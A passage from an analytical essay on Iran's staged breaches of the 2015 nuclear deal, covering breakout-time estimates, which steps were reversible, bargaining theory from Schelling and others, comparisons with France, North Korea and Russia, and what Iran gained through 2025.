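| Late February 2020 | 3.8 months (range 3.1 to 4.6) | Albright and Burkhard |
| June 2020 | 3 to 6 months | Arms Control Association |

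The growing stock was a large part of the reason. Iran had 372.3 kg of enriched uranium on 3 November and 1,020.9 kg on 19 February, five times the limit. By 20 May it had 1,571.6 kg. (These are weights of uranium alone. The gas containing it weighs about one and a half times as much, and analysts often quote that figure instead.)

A larger stock of low-enriched uranium shortens breakout time most sharply once it is enough for a bomb. Albright and Burkhard model enrichment in four stages: from natural uranium to 3.5%, then to 20%, to 60% and to weapons grade. A country with enough low-enriched uranium can skip the first stage. With less, it has to put some natural uranium through all four stages, which takes longer.

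The small increase in purity turned out to matter more than it had seemed to in July. Iran would have needed about 1,250 kg of uranium gas at 3.5% to skip the first stage, but only about 900 kg at 4.5%. In late February it had about 1,113 kg of gas above 2%, the part that Albright and Burkhard considered usable. That was enough if most of it was close to 4.5%, but not if the average was 3.5%. They also estimated that the extra percentage point could shorten breakout time by up to 15 to 20%.

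The third step mattered less for breakout than its capacity figures suggest. Albright and Burkhard left the pilot plant's advanced machines out of their estimate because using them in a breakout would be complicated and probably not save time. The fourth step did matter for breakout, because Fordow's IR-1s were ordinary production machines. The fifth had no effect of its own yet, because Iran had not used the freedom it had claimed.

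### Why the estimates differ

Analysts disagreed most about whether Iran, in a rush for a bomb, would reinstall the roughly 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges it had put into storage at Natanz under the deal. The US Department of Energy assumed that it would not, which gave the well-known breakout estimate of twelve months. Albright and Burkhard thought reinstallation more likely, because the IR-2m was one of Iran's best centrifuges and available in large numbers.

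On Albright and Burkhard's own assumptions, breakout time fell from seven or eight months to 3.8, a large drop of about half. The common comparison of their February estimate of 3.8 months with the official twelve is misleading. It suggests a drop of more than two-thirds, but their estimate includes the stored IR-2ms and the official figure does not, so some of the apparent effect of Iran's steps comes from the change in method.

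The purity of the stock was also uncertain, because the IAEA reported most of the new uranium only as "up to 4.5%". Assuming 4.5%, Albright and Burkhard got 3.1 months without set-up time, or about 3.5 with it. Assuming 3.5%, they got 4.6 months, including set-up time. Their central figure of 3.8 is the average of 3.1 and 4.6, so it is less precise than it looks.

Analysts also have to guess how well the centrifuges would work. The New York Times reported in 2015 that American officials could test their assumptions about the IR-1 on their own cascade. The advanced models had no comparable public record. Estimates depend, too, on how many centrifuges would break, how fast Iran could rearrange its cascades and how much material it would waste. Albright and Burkhard describe their figure as a credible worst case, not a best guess.

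The Arms Control Association cites a leaked assessment, given to Israel's defence minister in June 2020, that Iran would need about two years to build a finished weapon, compared with six months to produce the material alone.

### What Iran could undo

On the day of the fifth step, according to The Iran Primer, Zarif wrote that "all 5 steps are reversible" if the other parties carried out their obligations effectively. Russia's foreign ministry agreed the next day that the suspension was reversible. Most of what Iran had done could in fact be undone.

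| What Iran had changed | How it could undo the change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Extra enriched uranium | Dilute it or ship it abroad | Nothing significant |
| Extra heavy water | Use it, sell it or store it abroad | Nothing significant |
| Purity of 4.5% | Readjust the cascades and dilute the product | Very little, since Iran had enriched to 20% before |
| Advanced centrifuges | Dismantle them and store them under seal | Experience of building and running them |
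| Enrichment at Fordow | Stop, and remove the uranium | Contaminated equipment |
| Number of IR-1s at Natanz | Nothing to undo by June 2020 | Nothing |

The methods in the table come mainly from the Arms Control Association's *Restoring the JCPOA's Nuclear Limits* (2022), which estimated that Iran could probably reverse most of its breaches within three months if it had the political will. By then Iran had a much larger programme and was enriching to 60%, so the physical work would presumably have taken less time in early 2020.

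The enriched uranium stockpile was the easiest part to reverse. Diluting the uranium to its natural level would have been a real concession, because Iran would have had to run it through the centrifuges again to recover its position. Shipping it abroad would probably have required American sanctions waivers, which the Arms Control Association recommended, but Iran could have returned to the stockpile limit by dilution alone.

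Fordow was harder to restore. Russia had been helping to convert the site to produce isotopes, but its state nuclear company, Rosatom, suspended the work in December 2019, saying uranium contamination had made it impossible to continue. An Iranian spokesman replied that experts from both countries were working on the problem. Iran could have replaced the contaminated centrifuges with clean IR-1s from storage, as the Arms Control Association suggested. So the damage was probably repairable, but repairing it would have taken more than switching the machines off.

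Advanced centrifuges raise a different problem, because engineers keep what they learned from running them even after the machines are dismantled. FDD wrote in November 2019 that Iran could reverse the increase in capacity but not the experience. It called several of Iran's violations non-reversible, but clearly explained why only for this one.

The IR-6 is an example of what Iran could learn. FDD estimated that a single machine could deliver 6.8 SWU a year, but it had no data on how the IR-6 performed in a cascade and had to assume a loss of about 10%. Over the next seven months Iran ran 30 of the machines together, then 72, then 135, and could see how often they broke and how much they produced. It would have kept that knowledge even if it had put every machine back into storage.

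It is less clear how useful this experience was in early 2020. Iran listed 15 types of centrifuge at the pilot plant, and FDD thought that a programme with so many designs was probably failing to develop a commercially viable one. Albright and Burkhard likewise saw no clear favourite among the types under test. But learning which designs work badly is also useful, and FDD added that some of the machines could be good enough for a weapons programme, where cost and efficiency matter less.

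The Arms Control Association accepted that Iran could not give up this knowledge but expected it to only slightly affect the twelve-month breakout time of a restored deal. Inspectors would immediately detect any attempt to take the advanced centrifuges out of storage. JINSA, an American advocacy group, was more worried. Its *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0* (2022) argued that a return to the old terms would let Iran keep these centrifuges in storage and bring them back quickly.

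Iran had already shown how quickly it could do this. On 8 September 2019 inspectors saw it begin preparing the pipes for two cascades, one of 164 IR-2ms and one of 164 IR-4s. FDD noted that both were accumulating enriched uranium by 30 October, less than eight weeks later. Sealing machines in a store can be reversed, just as installing them can. The Arms Control Association was right that inspectors would see the machines come out, but the time to respond would then be limited to the time Iran needed to reinstall them, which its experience would shorten.

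The lasting gain from the third step grew with every month that the other parties did not meet Iran's demands. At the time of Zarif's claim, Iran had one full cascade each of IR-2ms and IR-4s, and a partial one of IR-6s. If the other parties had met its demands that winter, the lasting gain would have been real but small. By the time the Arms Control Association and JINSA were writing, Iran had more than 1,000 IR-2ms running at the main Natanz plant, and its engineers had over two more years of experience.

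Zarif's claim is therefore accurate about Iran's commitments but too strong about their effects. Iran could have resumed every commitment it had suspended, including the limit on research. However, that limit was partly meant to stop Iran from learning how to run better centrifuges, and its engineers would have kept what they had learned even after it was restored.

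## Why small announced breaches might move other governments

Iran's offer combined Zarif's promise that Iran could reverse its five steps with the prospect of more steps if the E3 did not restore Iran's oil sales and banking. It is not obvious why such small breaches should move anyone. Much of the explanation comes from Cold War writing about threats.

### Dividing a threat

Large threats are often hard to believe, because carrying them out would also hurt the government that makes them. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling used foreign aid to show how smaller threats can work better. If a donor threatens to end all its aid as soon as the recipient misuses any, the recipient may not believe it, because ending the aid would hurt both. If the donor instead threatens to cut aid a little after each small misuse, it can easily carry out the threat. A recipient that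 doubts this at first will learn otherwise after a few cuts.

Iran's first step fits this reasoning. In May 2019, the E3 could reasonably have doubted a threat to abandon the whole deal, because Iran valued its standing as the side that had kept its word. Going 1% over a limit did Iran very little harm and showed that it would do what it had announced.

Dividing an act into small steps can also leave the other side without a proportionate reply. Schelling observes that if retaliation comes only "in the large economy size", a series of small steps may never include an act dramatic enough to trigger it. Snapback was such a reply because it would restore all the old UN sanctions or none of them, a large penalty for a 1% breach. Schelling's remedy is for the threatened side to divide its reply too, so that each step brings a small penalty.

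Small announced breaches resemble *salami tactics*. Schelling illustrates these in *The Art of Commitment* with a child told not to go in the water. The child puts its feet in from the bank, then stands up, then wades a little, and soon the parent is calling to it not to swim out of sight. *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article on how states expand without starting a major war, describes repeated, limited faits accomplis, which are changes that a government makes first and leaves others to accept or reverse.

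A government using salami tactics wants to keep each small gain and hopes that nobody will react. It may even pretend that a breach was an accident. Iran wanted a reaction, so it announced its deadlines and let inspectors measure the results. But both tactics produce the same series of small breaches, which is a problem for the target. If no concession comes, even a government that was bargaining sincerely ends up with the gains.

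### Making the other side act

Schelling distinguishes deterrence, which aims to stop someone from doing something, from *compellence*, which aims to make someone do something. Iran was attempting compellence, which is usually harder because the government making the threat has to move first. It often has to start the punishment and keep it up until the other side gives way, so it must be able to endure the harm to itself for that long.

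Compellence also needs a deadline that gives the target enough time to comply, but not so much that compliance becomes unnecessary. Dina Esfandiary, writing for Good Authority in May 2019, traced Iran's sixty days to the 65 days of the deal's dispute procedure, which would leave Iran five days to decide whether to carry out its threats. That may explain why Iran chose sixty days, but the length of the procedure has little to do with how quickly the E3 could act. The E3 could promise a credit line in that time, but could hardly reopen banking channels that companies had closed for fear of American penalties.

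A threat also has to include a promise not to carry it out if the other side complies. "Stop or I will shoot" gives a person no reason to stop unless they believe that stopping will save them. Schelling notes that ordinary blackmailers have the same difficulty, since a victim who pays once may have to pay again. He met the same problem at home when he hinted that bad behaviour might make him angry and one of his children pointed out that "Daddy's mad already".

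Pauly points out in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* that governments generally withhold force until they use it, but often keep sanctions in place until they decide to lift them. Iran's steps worked like sanctions. The E3 were already living with the breach, so Iran had to convince them that the breach would end.

Giving way to compellence is also embarrassing. A government that refrains from an attack can say it never meant to attack, but one that suddenly complies after an ultimatum has obviously yielded. Schelling therefore sees some value in vague or private demands, which are easier to meet without humiliation. Iran's demands were public and fairly precise, which helped the E3 understand what Iran wanted but made it harder for them to grant it without appearing to reward a breach.

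### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman writes that dissatisfied members of an organisation can leave, which he calls exit, or stay and complain, which he calls voice. Complaints carry more weight when the members could leave, but members who do leave usually lose their say. Hirschman treats a boycott as a mixture of the two, because the members stop taking part but do so to change a policy and promise to come back.

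In graduated noncompliance, a government stops meeting its obligations one at a time while remaining in the agreement. *Understanding Iran's Nuclear Escalation Strategy* (Brewer and Tabatabai, 2019) describes the practical advantages of this approach for Iran. Iran would have lost the diplomatic high ground by leaving the deal outright, and it probably preferred that the Europeans take the blame for any collapse. A UN arms embargo on Iran would also expire in October 2020 if the deal survived until then.

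These advantages also weakened the final threat in the series, which was to leave the agreement. The more a government gains from staying, the less its partners need to fear that it will leave.

### What a small breach proves

Governments have reasons to exaggerate their determination, so their partners look for signals that a bluffing government would not send. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds. A leader can *sink costs*, for example by paying to mobilise troops, or *tie hands*, by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon. In the paper's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, but this creates a greater risk of war.

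Iran did some of both. It announced deadlines that it would have been embarrassing to let pass, and it spent money on new centrifuge cascades. But a cascade also speeds up any later dash for a bomb, which complicates the signal. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, models a similar case, in which mobilising troops is expensive but also improves the chance of winning a war. Bluffing is possible in that model. By analogy, the E3 could not be sure from the new centrifuges alone that Iran was ready to go much further.

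Experiments raise another doubt about small steps. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two types of cost to Fearon's sunk costs and tied hands. Instalment costs are incurred in the future whatever the other side does, as with the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are incurred at once, but the sender can offset them later by carrying out the threat. In the experiments, sunk costs, tied hands and instalment costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low.

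On those results, a 1% breach should persuade almost nobody that a government is determined, because the government sacrifices so little by making it. Schelling's argument still holds, since it depends more on a record of kept announcements than on the sacrifice involved in any one of them. But the results do suggest that the early steps will mostly fail to produce concessions, and that a government using the tactic should expect to need the later ones.

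### Bargaining with the ability to build a bomb

Governments have bargained before with *nuclear latency*, the technical capacity to make a nuclear weapon without yet having one. While seeking the return of Okinawa from the United States in the 1960s, Japan hinted that it might keep its nuclear options open. Libya gave up its centrifuges in 2003 in exchange for sanctions relief. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2018), the government under pressure may well concede, provided that the other government also promises to forgo nuclear weapons.

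These two requirements conflict. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, argues that a government close to a bomb can make a very credible threat but struggles to convince anyone that it will stop. A government far from a bomb has the opposite problem. Volpe places the "sweet spot" between them at roughly the point where a country becomes able to produce the material for a weapon. The evidence comes from three countries, South Korea, Japan and North Korea, so the exact location is uncertain, but the reasoning does not depend on it.

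Volpe (2015) explains in *Proliferation Persuasion* that nuclear programmes become harder to redirect as they mature, so with each advance a government must give up more to make a promise of restraint convincing. A less capable programme can therefore win more concessions. Iran had passed the point of greatest leverage long before 2019, having already enriched uranium to 20%. Volpe found that a government with an advanced programme can still reassure others if it accepts large sacrifices at the outset for modest rewards, but in 2019 Iran was asking for its rewards first.

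### Five conditions

Taken together, these arguments imply that graduated noncompliance needs five things to work:

1. Each step hurts the target more than it hurts the breaching government, which has to keep up the pressure until the target yields.
2. The target believes that the next step will come.
3. The target believes that the steps will stop, and that no new demand will follow, once it has met the present one.
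4. The target is able to grant the demand, and to do so before the deadline.
5. No single step is serious enough to justify a drastic reply.

A dissenting member of a pause agreement would have to meet the same conditions. The fifth is the easiest to misjudge, because nobody knows in advance where the line is. Esfandiary wrote in May 2019 that Iran understood that enriching uranium at Fordow would immediately look like a significant violation and invite further sanctions. Iran did so six months later, and the E3 still waited until January to start the dispute procedure. Schelling warns of the opposite case, in which the Soviet Union gradually increased its military presence in Cuba, apparently unaware until the crisis of 1962 that there was a limit to what the United States would accept.

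### A worked example with invented numbers

A target facing a series of steps can wait, concede or retaliate. Suppose it loses 6 units by conceding and 12 by retaliating. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Let L be the harm that the breaching government could still spare the target, either by undoing steps it has taken or by not taking the ones it threatens. Harm from threatened steps counts in proportion to how likely they are. Let p be the chance, in the target's opinion, that the breaching government would really stop after a concession. Finally, let U be harm that nobody can undo. The target then expects to lose:

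- U + L if it waits;
- U + 6 + (1 − p) × L if it concedes;
- U + 12 if it retaliates, assuming for simplicity that retaliation ends the series.

| Situation | U | L | p | Wait | Concede | Retaliate | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small step, more of them doubtful | 0 | 4 | 80% | 4 | 6.8 | 12 | Wait |
| Several steps, more of them likely | 0 | 10 | 80% | 10 | 8 | 12 | Concede |
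| The same steps, little trust | 0 | 10 | 30% | 10 | 13 | 12 | Wait |
| Larger steps, little trust | 0 | 15 | 30% | 15 | 16.5 | 12 | Retaliate |
| Several steps, part of the harm permanent | 4 | 6 | 80% | 10 | 11.2 | 16 | Wait |
| No steps left to threaten | 0 | 5 | 80% | 5 | 7 | 12 | Wait |

In the second row, for instance, the steps already taken do harm worth 4. The target also sees a 75% chance of further harm worth 8, which adds 6 and brings L to 10.

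The target does better by conceding than by waiting only if p × L is greater than the cost of the concession. Because trust (p) and pressure (L) are multiplied, a lot of one cannot make up for almost none of the other. With p at 30%, L would have to pass 20 before conceding was better than waiting, but the target would retaliate once L passed 12. In this example, a distrusted government cannot get a concession however hard it pushes.

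The same is true if the target cannot grant the demand. It can then only wait or retaliate, and each further step moves it towards retaliation.

Breaches also harm the government that commits them. Suppose the concession it wants is worth 5 to it, and each step sets it back 2 through lost goodwill and new penalties. After three steps it has lost 6, more than the concession is worth, so it would have done better never to start. It may still continue, because it can't recover the 6, and losing 2 more on another step might gain it 5.

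The example leaves out a lot. Real governments do not know how much the others stand to lose, they care about their reputation with third parties, and when several of them are the target together, they may disagree about what to do.

### Reversible steps, permanent steps and the end of the series

The second and fifth rows of the table show a tension in the tactic. The target suffers harm worth 10 in both, but in the fifth row 4 of it is permanent. Conceding can't remove that part, so it gives the target no reason to concede. A reversible step does give the target a reason, because conceding can end the harm. But because the breaching government can undo the step, it may not frighten the target much, and the target can delay its decision at little risk.

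A permanent step therefore exerts most of its pressure before the government takes it, when the target can still prevent it. Afterwards it is useful only as evidence that more steps will follow. By that standard, Iran's centrifuge research was a poor bargaining move. It was the step with the most lasting effect, but Iran took it in September 2019, and Brewer and Tabatabai considered it less eye-catching than the return to Fordow.

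Dividing the promises as well is one way to ease the tension. Schelling imagines two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each might be tempted to cheat after the other has paid. If they pay in many small contributions, neither risks more than one contribution at a time, and each can see that the other is keeping the agreement. In the same way, a breaching government could undo one step in return for one part of the relief it wants. This works only if the target can also deliver its concession in parts.

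A government also runs out of steps eventually, because an agreement has only so many limits to breach. It can make them last longer only by taking smaller steps, which put less pressure on other governments. Schelling writes that an advance that never quite arrives, like Zeno's tortoise, gives nobody a reason to move out of the way.

Once the easy limits are gone, the remaining steps are much more dangerous. In December 2019 Brewer and Tabatabai listed what Iran might do next. It could enrich uranium to 20% or reduce inspectors' access. It could also drop its promises not to reprocess spent fuel or do work related to weapon design, or leave the deal or even the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons. Work on weapon design, or leaving the NPT, might well provoke the drastic response that small steps are meant to avoid.

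Iran was also becoming less predictable by then. It gave no serious public warning before announcing its return to Fordow. A few days earlier it had announced new centrifuge research, which many people took to be the fourth step. Omer Carmi had foreseen some of this difficulty before the first announcement. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Six Potential Nuclear Steps*, he wrote that Iran was so far from getting what it demanded of Europe that its threats could push it into a corner.

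### France, 1965–66

Other governments have suspended their duties under an agreement without at first leaving it. None of the three considered here used a timetable like Iran's, so their cases are better evidence about the five conditions than about regular deadlines.

In the summer of 1965 France stopped attending the Council of the European Economic Community, where ministers from the six member states took decisions. The dispute began over how to pay for the common farm policy. The Commission, the Community's executive, had tied the funding to an increase in its own powers and those of the European Parliament, and President Charles de Gaulle opposed that increase. In September he also objected to majority voting, which was due to cover many more subjects from January 1966. France wanted to keep a veto wherever its important interests were at stake.

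The other five members refused to change the treaty, but they did not punish France. They kept meeting and invited France to talks without the Commission. In January 1966 all six agreed to the Luxembourg Compromise, under which they would try to find a solution everyone could accept when very important interests were at stake. France added that discussion must then continue until they were unanimous. The five did not agree, and the text recorded the disagreement.

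France returned and got most of what it wanted in practice. The treaty's voting rules did not change, but ministers seldom used majority votes on contentious subjects until the 1980s. They agreed on farm funding in May 1966 without giving the Parliament the new powers.

The fourth condition mattered a great deal here. The five could meet the demand with a carefully worded statement and some restraint in how they voted. They could also believe that France would stop, since it had kept applying the existing rules and stood to gain a great deal from the farm policy. The first condition is more doubtful, because the boycott gave both sides reason to settle. It stalled the Community's business, but it also angered French farmers, and de Gaulle failed to win the presidential election outright in its first round that December.

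### North Korea, 1993–94

North Korea announced on 12 March 1993 that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA had asked to inspect two sites that might reveal how much plutonium the country had made. North Korea objected to the request and to American military exercises with South Korea, and wanted direct talks and security assurances from the United States. According to Volpe, it also threatened to produce plutonium for weapons unless it received help with energy.

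The treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. On 11 June, one day before its withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it in a joint statement with the United States, which gave assurances against the threat and use of force and agreed to keep talking. North Korea kept the threat of leaving because it could resume the withdrawal at any time.

The fifth condition nearly failed the following year. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. The spent fuel contained enough plutonium for several bombs, and unloading it destroyed evidence that inspectors needed. The United States prepared to seek UN sanctions, and its military studied an attack on the site. The crisis eased after former president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang in June.

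In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme. In return, the United States agreed to arrange two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. The two governments divided the exchange into stages, much as Schelling had recommended. Volpe adds that North Korea's promise was easier to believe because Washington knew the regime's survival briefly depended on the energy imports.

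North Korea had therefore won a large concession, though at considerable risk of war. The arrangement collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme and fuel deliveries stopped. In January 2003 North Korea revived its withdrawal from the NPT and claimed only one day of the notice period was left. It tested a nuclear device in 2006.

### Russia, from 2023

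The 2010 New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and provided for inspections and data exchanges. Russia began to withdraw from this cooperation before it announced a suspension. In August 2022 it barred the resumption of inspections, which both countries had halted during the pandemic, and in November it postponed a meeting of the treaty's commission. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation on 21 February 2023, but Russia said it would still respect the numerical limits.

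The Russian foreign ministry said the decision could be reversed if Washington showed the political will for a general de-escalation. In effect, Russia wanted the United States to end a policy Moscow saw as hostile, above all military support for Ukraine. Putin also said that any return to discussions would have to take account of the British and French nuclear arsenals.

The United States called Russia's suspension of New START legally invalid but took similar steps itself. By June 2023 it had stopped sharing most of its data and notifications and had revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Like Russia, it kept to the limit on warheads. It described its measures as proportionate and reversible, and did not change its policy on Ukraine in return for Russia's cooperation.

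Russia's suspension of New START failed to meet several of the conditions. Each side lost a similar amount of information about the other's forces, so the suspension did not clearly hurt the United States more. Russia's demand was vague and far larger than the inspections it was offering to restore. Its promise to respect the treaty's limits reassured the United States about the risk it would have feared most, a rapid build-up of warheads, and gave it a good reason to wait. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and inspections had not resumed.

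## What Iran gained and lost, 2019 to 2026

Iran's demands in 2019, for oil sales and banking, were much clearer than Russia's in 2023. When Iran took its fifth step in January 2020, the E3 had opened a trade channel that had not yet completed a sale, and France had proposed a loan that needed American permission.

### INSTEX

The E3 founded INSTEX, the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges, in January 2019, while Iran was still complying with the deal. Banks were refusing to handle Iranian payments for fear of American penalties, so INSTEX was meant to let companies trade without moving money across the border. A European company that bought Iranian goods would pay a European company that had sold goods to Iran. A partner institution in Iran would arrange for the Iranian buyer to pay the Iranian seller.

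This works only as far as trade is balanced. Suppose European companies sell Iran goods worth €100 million and buy goods worth €20 million (both figures are invented). The buyers' payments cover a fifth of what the sellers are owed, and INSTEX has to find the other €80 million. Iranian oil sales to Europe would have closed the gap, but they ended in May 2019, when the United States cancelled the waivers that had allowed them. According to Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*, European governments never worked out how to supply the missing euros.

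INSTEX completed its first transaction in March 2020, a sale of about €500,000 of medication for blood conditions. In June the UK government's *E3 foreign ministers' statement on the JCPoA* described INSTEX as "fully operational and facilitating transactions". INSTEX never completed another transaction, and its owners, by then ten European governments, voted to dissolve it on 9 March 2023.

In *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (2023), published by the UK government, the E3 blamed Iran, writing that it had agreed to a single transaction and then blocked other proposals for political reasons. Somewhat inconsistently, they also wrote that the owners had decided to liquidate INSTEX "for exclusively commercial reasons". According to the Financial Tribune, Iran's foreign ministry replied that the Europeans themselves had proposed INSTEX as a way to meet their commitments.

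Bourse & Bazaar puts most of the blame on the Europeans, who gave the project little money and at first left it to officials who were often very junior and knew little about trade with Iran. Finance ministries and central banks often resisted helping. The article's author had co-written the first public proposal for such a company and so had a stake in the idea, but makes specific criticisms and concedes that Iran did not cooperate fully. The E3's complaint mostly concerns the period after the first sale, so it does not explain why that sale took more than a year.

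### France's credit line

In August 2019, after Iran's second step, President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed a $15 billion credit line, secured by future Iranian oil sales, in return for Iran going back to full compliance. That was about half of what Iran earned from oil exports in a year, according to Sanger, Erlanger and Nossiter (2019), in *France Dangles $15 Billion Bailout for Iran*.

Araghchi, then Iran's deputy foreign minister, soon named the same sum. The Algemeiner's *Iran Gives Europe Two More Months to Save Nuclear Deal* (2019) quotes him as saying that Iran would return to full implementation if it received $15 billion over four months, and would otherwise keep reducing its compliance. Europe could buy that much oil or lend Iran the money, which he called "a pre-sale of oil". The French credit was to run until the end of the year, so the two governments largely agreed on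 the amount and the period.

France and Iran were further apart on what Iran would give in return. Iran was offering only to undo its nuclear steps. The French foreign minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, told reporters that France also wanted security in the Gulf and talks on the region and on Iran's nuclear programme after 2025 (Irish and Hafezi, Reuters).

These extra conditions also make it hard to attribute the French offer to the nuclear steps alone. That summer Iran had shot down an American drone and seized a British-flagged tanker, and the United States blamed it for attacks on other ships. Macron had to worry about a possible war as well as the deal.

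The loan depended on American approval. At the G7 summit in August, Trump ruled out lifting sanctions but said the United States might support "a short-term line of credit or loan" from other countries, according to The Iran Primer. Le Drian said the plan assumed the United States would grant waivers. Iran's government spokesman, Ali Rabiei, said Iran would keep its commitments if France could get American approval and announce it.

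France did not get US approval for the credit line. On 4 September Brian Hook, the State Department's envoy for Iran, ruled out any exceptions or waivers. Ten days later drones and missiles hit two Saudi oil plants, and both the United States and the E3 blamed Iran. The United States then placed Iran's central bank under terrorism sanctions, which made any large loan even harder, and France never opened the credit line.

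### American pressure and the E3's complaint

The United States wanted far more than a return to the deal's limits. The Arms Control Association's *French Proposal on Hold as Tensions Mount* lists the American aims as an end to Iranian enrichment, curbs on missiles, an end to support for armed groups in the region and fundamental changes in policy. Radio Farda, an American-funded broadcaster, pointed out that a European loan would weaken the economic pressure meant to achieve these aims.

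Washington also pressured the E3 directly. Early in January 2020 it threatened a 25% tariff on European cars unless they started the deal's dispute procedure, and Germany's defence minister later confirmed that there had been a threat. The E3 started the procedure on 14 January, nine days after Iran's fifth step. The threat may have affected the timing, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the E3 had already warned in November, after Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow, that they might use the procedure.

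In a statement published by the German Federal Foreign Office, the E3 wrote that they were "not joining a campaign to implement maximum pressure against Iran". They wanted Iran back in full compliance. But they also wrote, as The Iran Primer records, that Iran's actions had "increasingly severe and non-reversible proliferation implications". Zarif had called all five steps reversible nine days earlier. If the E3 meant this, they thought some of the harm would remain even if they gave Iran what it wanted.

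On 20 January Zarif threatened that Iran would leave the NPT if the E3 took their complaint to the Security Council. Four days later Borrell (2020) extended the timeline, citing the complexity of the issues, and reported in *Statement by High Representative Josep Borrell following consultations with JCPOA participants* that all the participants were determined to preserve the deal. It is unclear whether Zarif's threat made any difference, but the E3 did not go to the Council for another five and a half years.

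By the spring of 2020, Iran had received very little of what it had asked for.

| What Iran wanted | What it had by spring 2020 |
|---|---|
| Oil sales | No European purchases and no French credit |
| Banking | One INSTEX sale, worth about €500,000 |
| No referral to the Security Council | An open complaint with no fixed deadline |
| An end to the UN arms embargo in October 2020 | On schedule, unless someone used snapback |

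The $15 billion that Araghchi had asked for was more than 25,000 times the value of the INSTEX sale.

Iran's clearest gain was the expiry of the arms embargo in October 2020. The United States had asked the Security Council in August to extend it, and only the Dominican Republic voted with it. The E3 rejected the American attempt to use snapback, and repeated this position in the UK government's *E3 foreign ministers' statement on the JCPoA* (2020) of 20 September. The E3 would probably have found it much harder to oppose Washington if Iran had left the deal too, or had already been enriching to 20%.

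### The law of December 2020

Iran's next moves came from parliament. On 27 November 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist whom Western governments regarded as the head of Iran's past work on nuclear weapons. Iran blamed Israel. Four days later parliament passed a law it had already been preparing, which ordered the government to:

- enrich uranium to 20% and produce at least 120 kg of it a year;
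- install 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges within three months;
- stop applying the Additional Protocol, with its wider inspections, unless the remaining parties restored oil sales and banking within about two months.

The demands and the two-month deadline were much like those of May 2019. But Rouhani had been able to choose the size of each earlier step, and even to leave the Arak reactor alone. The new law took most of that choice away. His government opposed the law as harmful to diplomacy. Joe Biden was about to become president and had promised to rejoin the deal if Iran complied.

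Iran began enriching to 20% at Fordow on 4 January 2021. In February it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, though it tried to keep this step reversible. Under a temporary arrangement with the IAEA, cameras would keep recording, and Iran would hold the recordings and either hand them over if sanctions ended or erase them if not. The arrangement broke down over the following year. Inspectors later reported that they had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made and could not fully reconstruct the missing record, so letting them return would not fully reverse the step.

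### From 20% to 60%

Most of Iran's later escalations came soon after an attack or a censure.

| Date | What Iran did | What had recently happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Enriched to 20% at Fordow | The killing of Fakhrizadeh and the new law |
| April 2021 | Enriched to 60% at Natanz | An explosion that damaged centrifuges at Natanz |
| June 2022 | Removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras | A critical resolution by the IAEA's Board |
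| November 2022 | Enriched to 60% at Fordow | Another critical resolution |
| December 2024 | Sharply increased its output of 60% uranium | Another critical resolution |
| July 2025 | Suspended cooperation with the IAEA | Israeli and American air strikes |

In 2019, Iran took its nuclear steps on a timetable and said what it wanted in return for stopping. Its later steps were more like retaliation, and a government that wanted to prevent the next one often had no clear demand to meet. In April 2021, for instance, Iran was retaliating for an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, and neither the E3 nor the United States could undo the explosion.

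The move to 60% greatly increased the danger. During the five steps Iran had enriched nothing above 4.5%, and the lowest published estimates of its breakout time were about three months. In February 2023 a senior American defence official put breakout time at about twelve days. The IAEA estimated that in mid-June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. The agency counts about 42 kg of such uranium as enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for ten.

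### The talks of 2021 and 2022

Iran and the remaining parties began talks in Vienna in April 2021 on restoring the deal, with American diplomats taking part indirectly. Iran now had much more to trade, but it wanted a guarantee that a future American president would not leave the deal again, and Biden could not give one. A hardliner won Iran's presidency in June, and the talks stopped for five months.

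In March 2022 the text of a deal was nearly complete. Russia delayed it by demanding that sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine not affect Russian trade with Iran. The United States refused to take the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, off its list of terrorist organisations. When the EU circulated what it called a final text in August, Iran asked for an end to the IAEA's investigation of uranium traces at undeclared sites. The E3 and the United States would not agree, and by autumn the talks had failed. By then Iran was also supplying drones to Russia and violently suppressing protests at home, which made a deal politically harder for Western governments.

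Iran's oil exports still recovered, to around 1.5 million barrels a day by 2024. Nearly all of it went to China, at a discount, and American enforcement of sanctions had loosened. Iran therefore regained, without the E3's help, part of what it had wanted in 2019.

### The strikes and the return of UN sanctions in 2025

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and opened new talks with Iran that April. On 12 June the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, the treaty that lets inspectors check that its nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, two days before a sixth round of US-Iran talks was due. American aircraft struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June.

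Alvira (2026) writes in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* that the finding "seemed to mark the beginning of a serious escalation" that culminated in the air strikes. The strikes began a day after the finding, but an air campaign of that size takes far longer to prepare.

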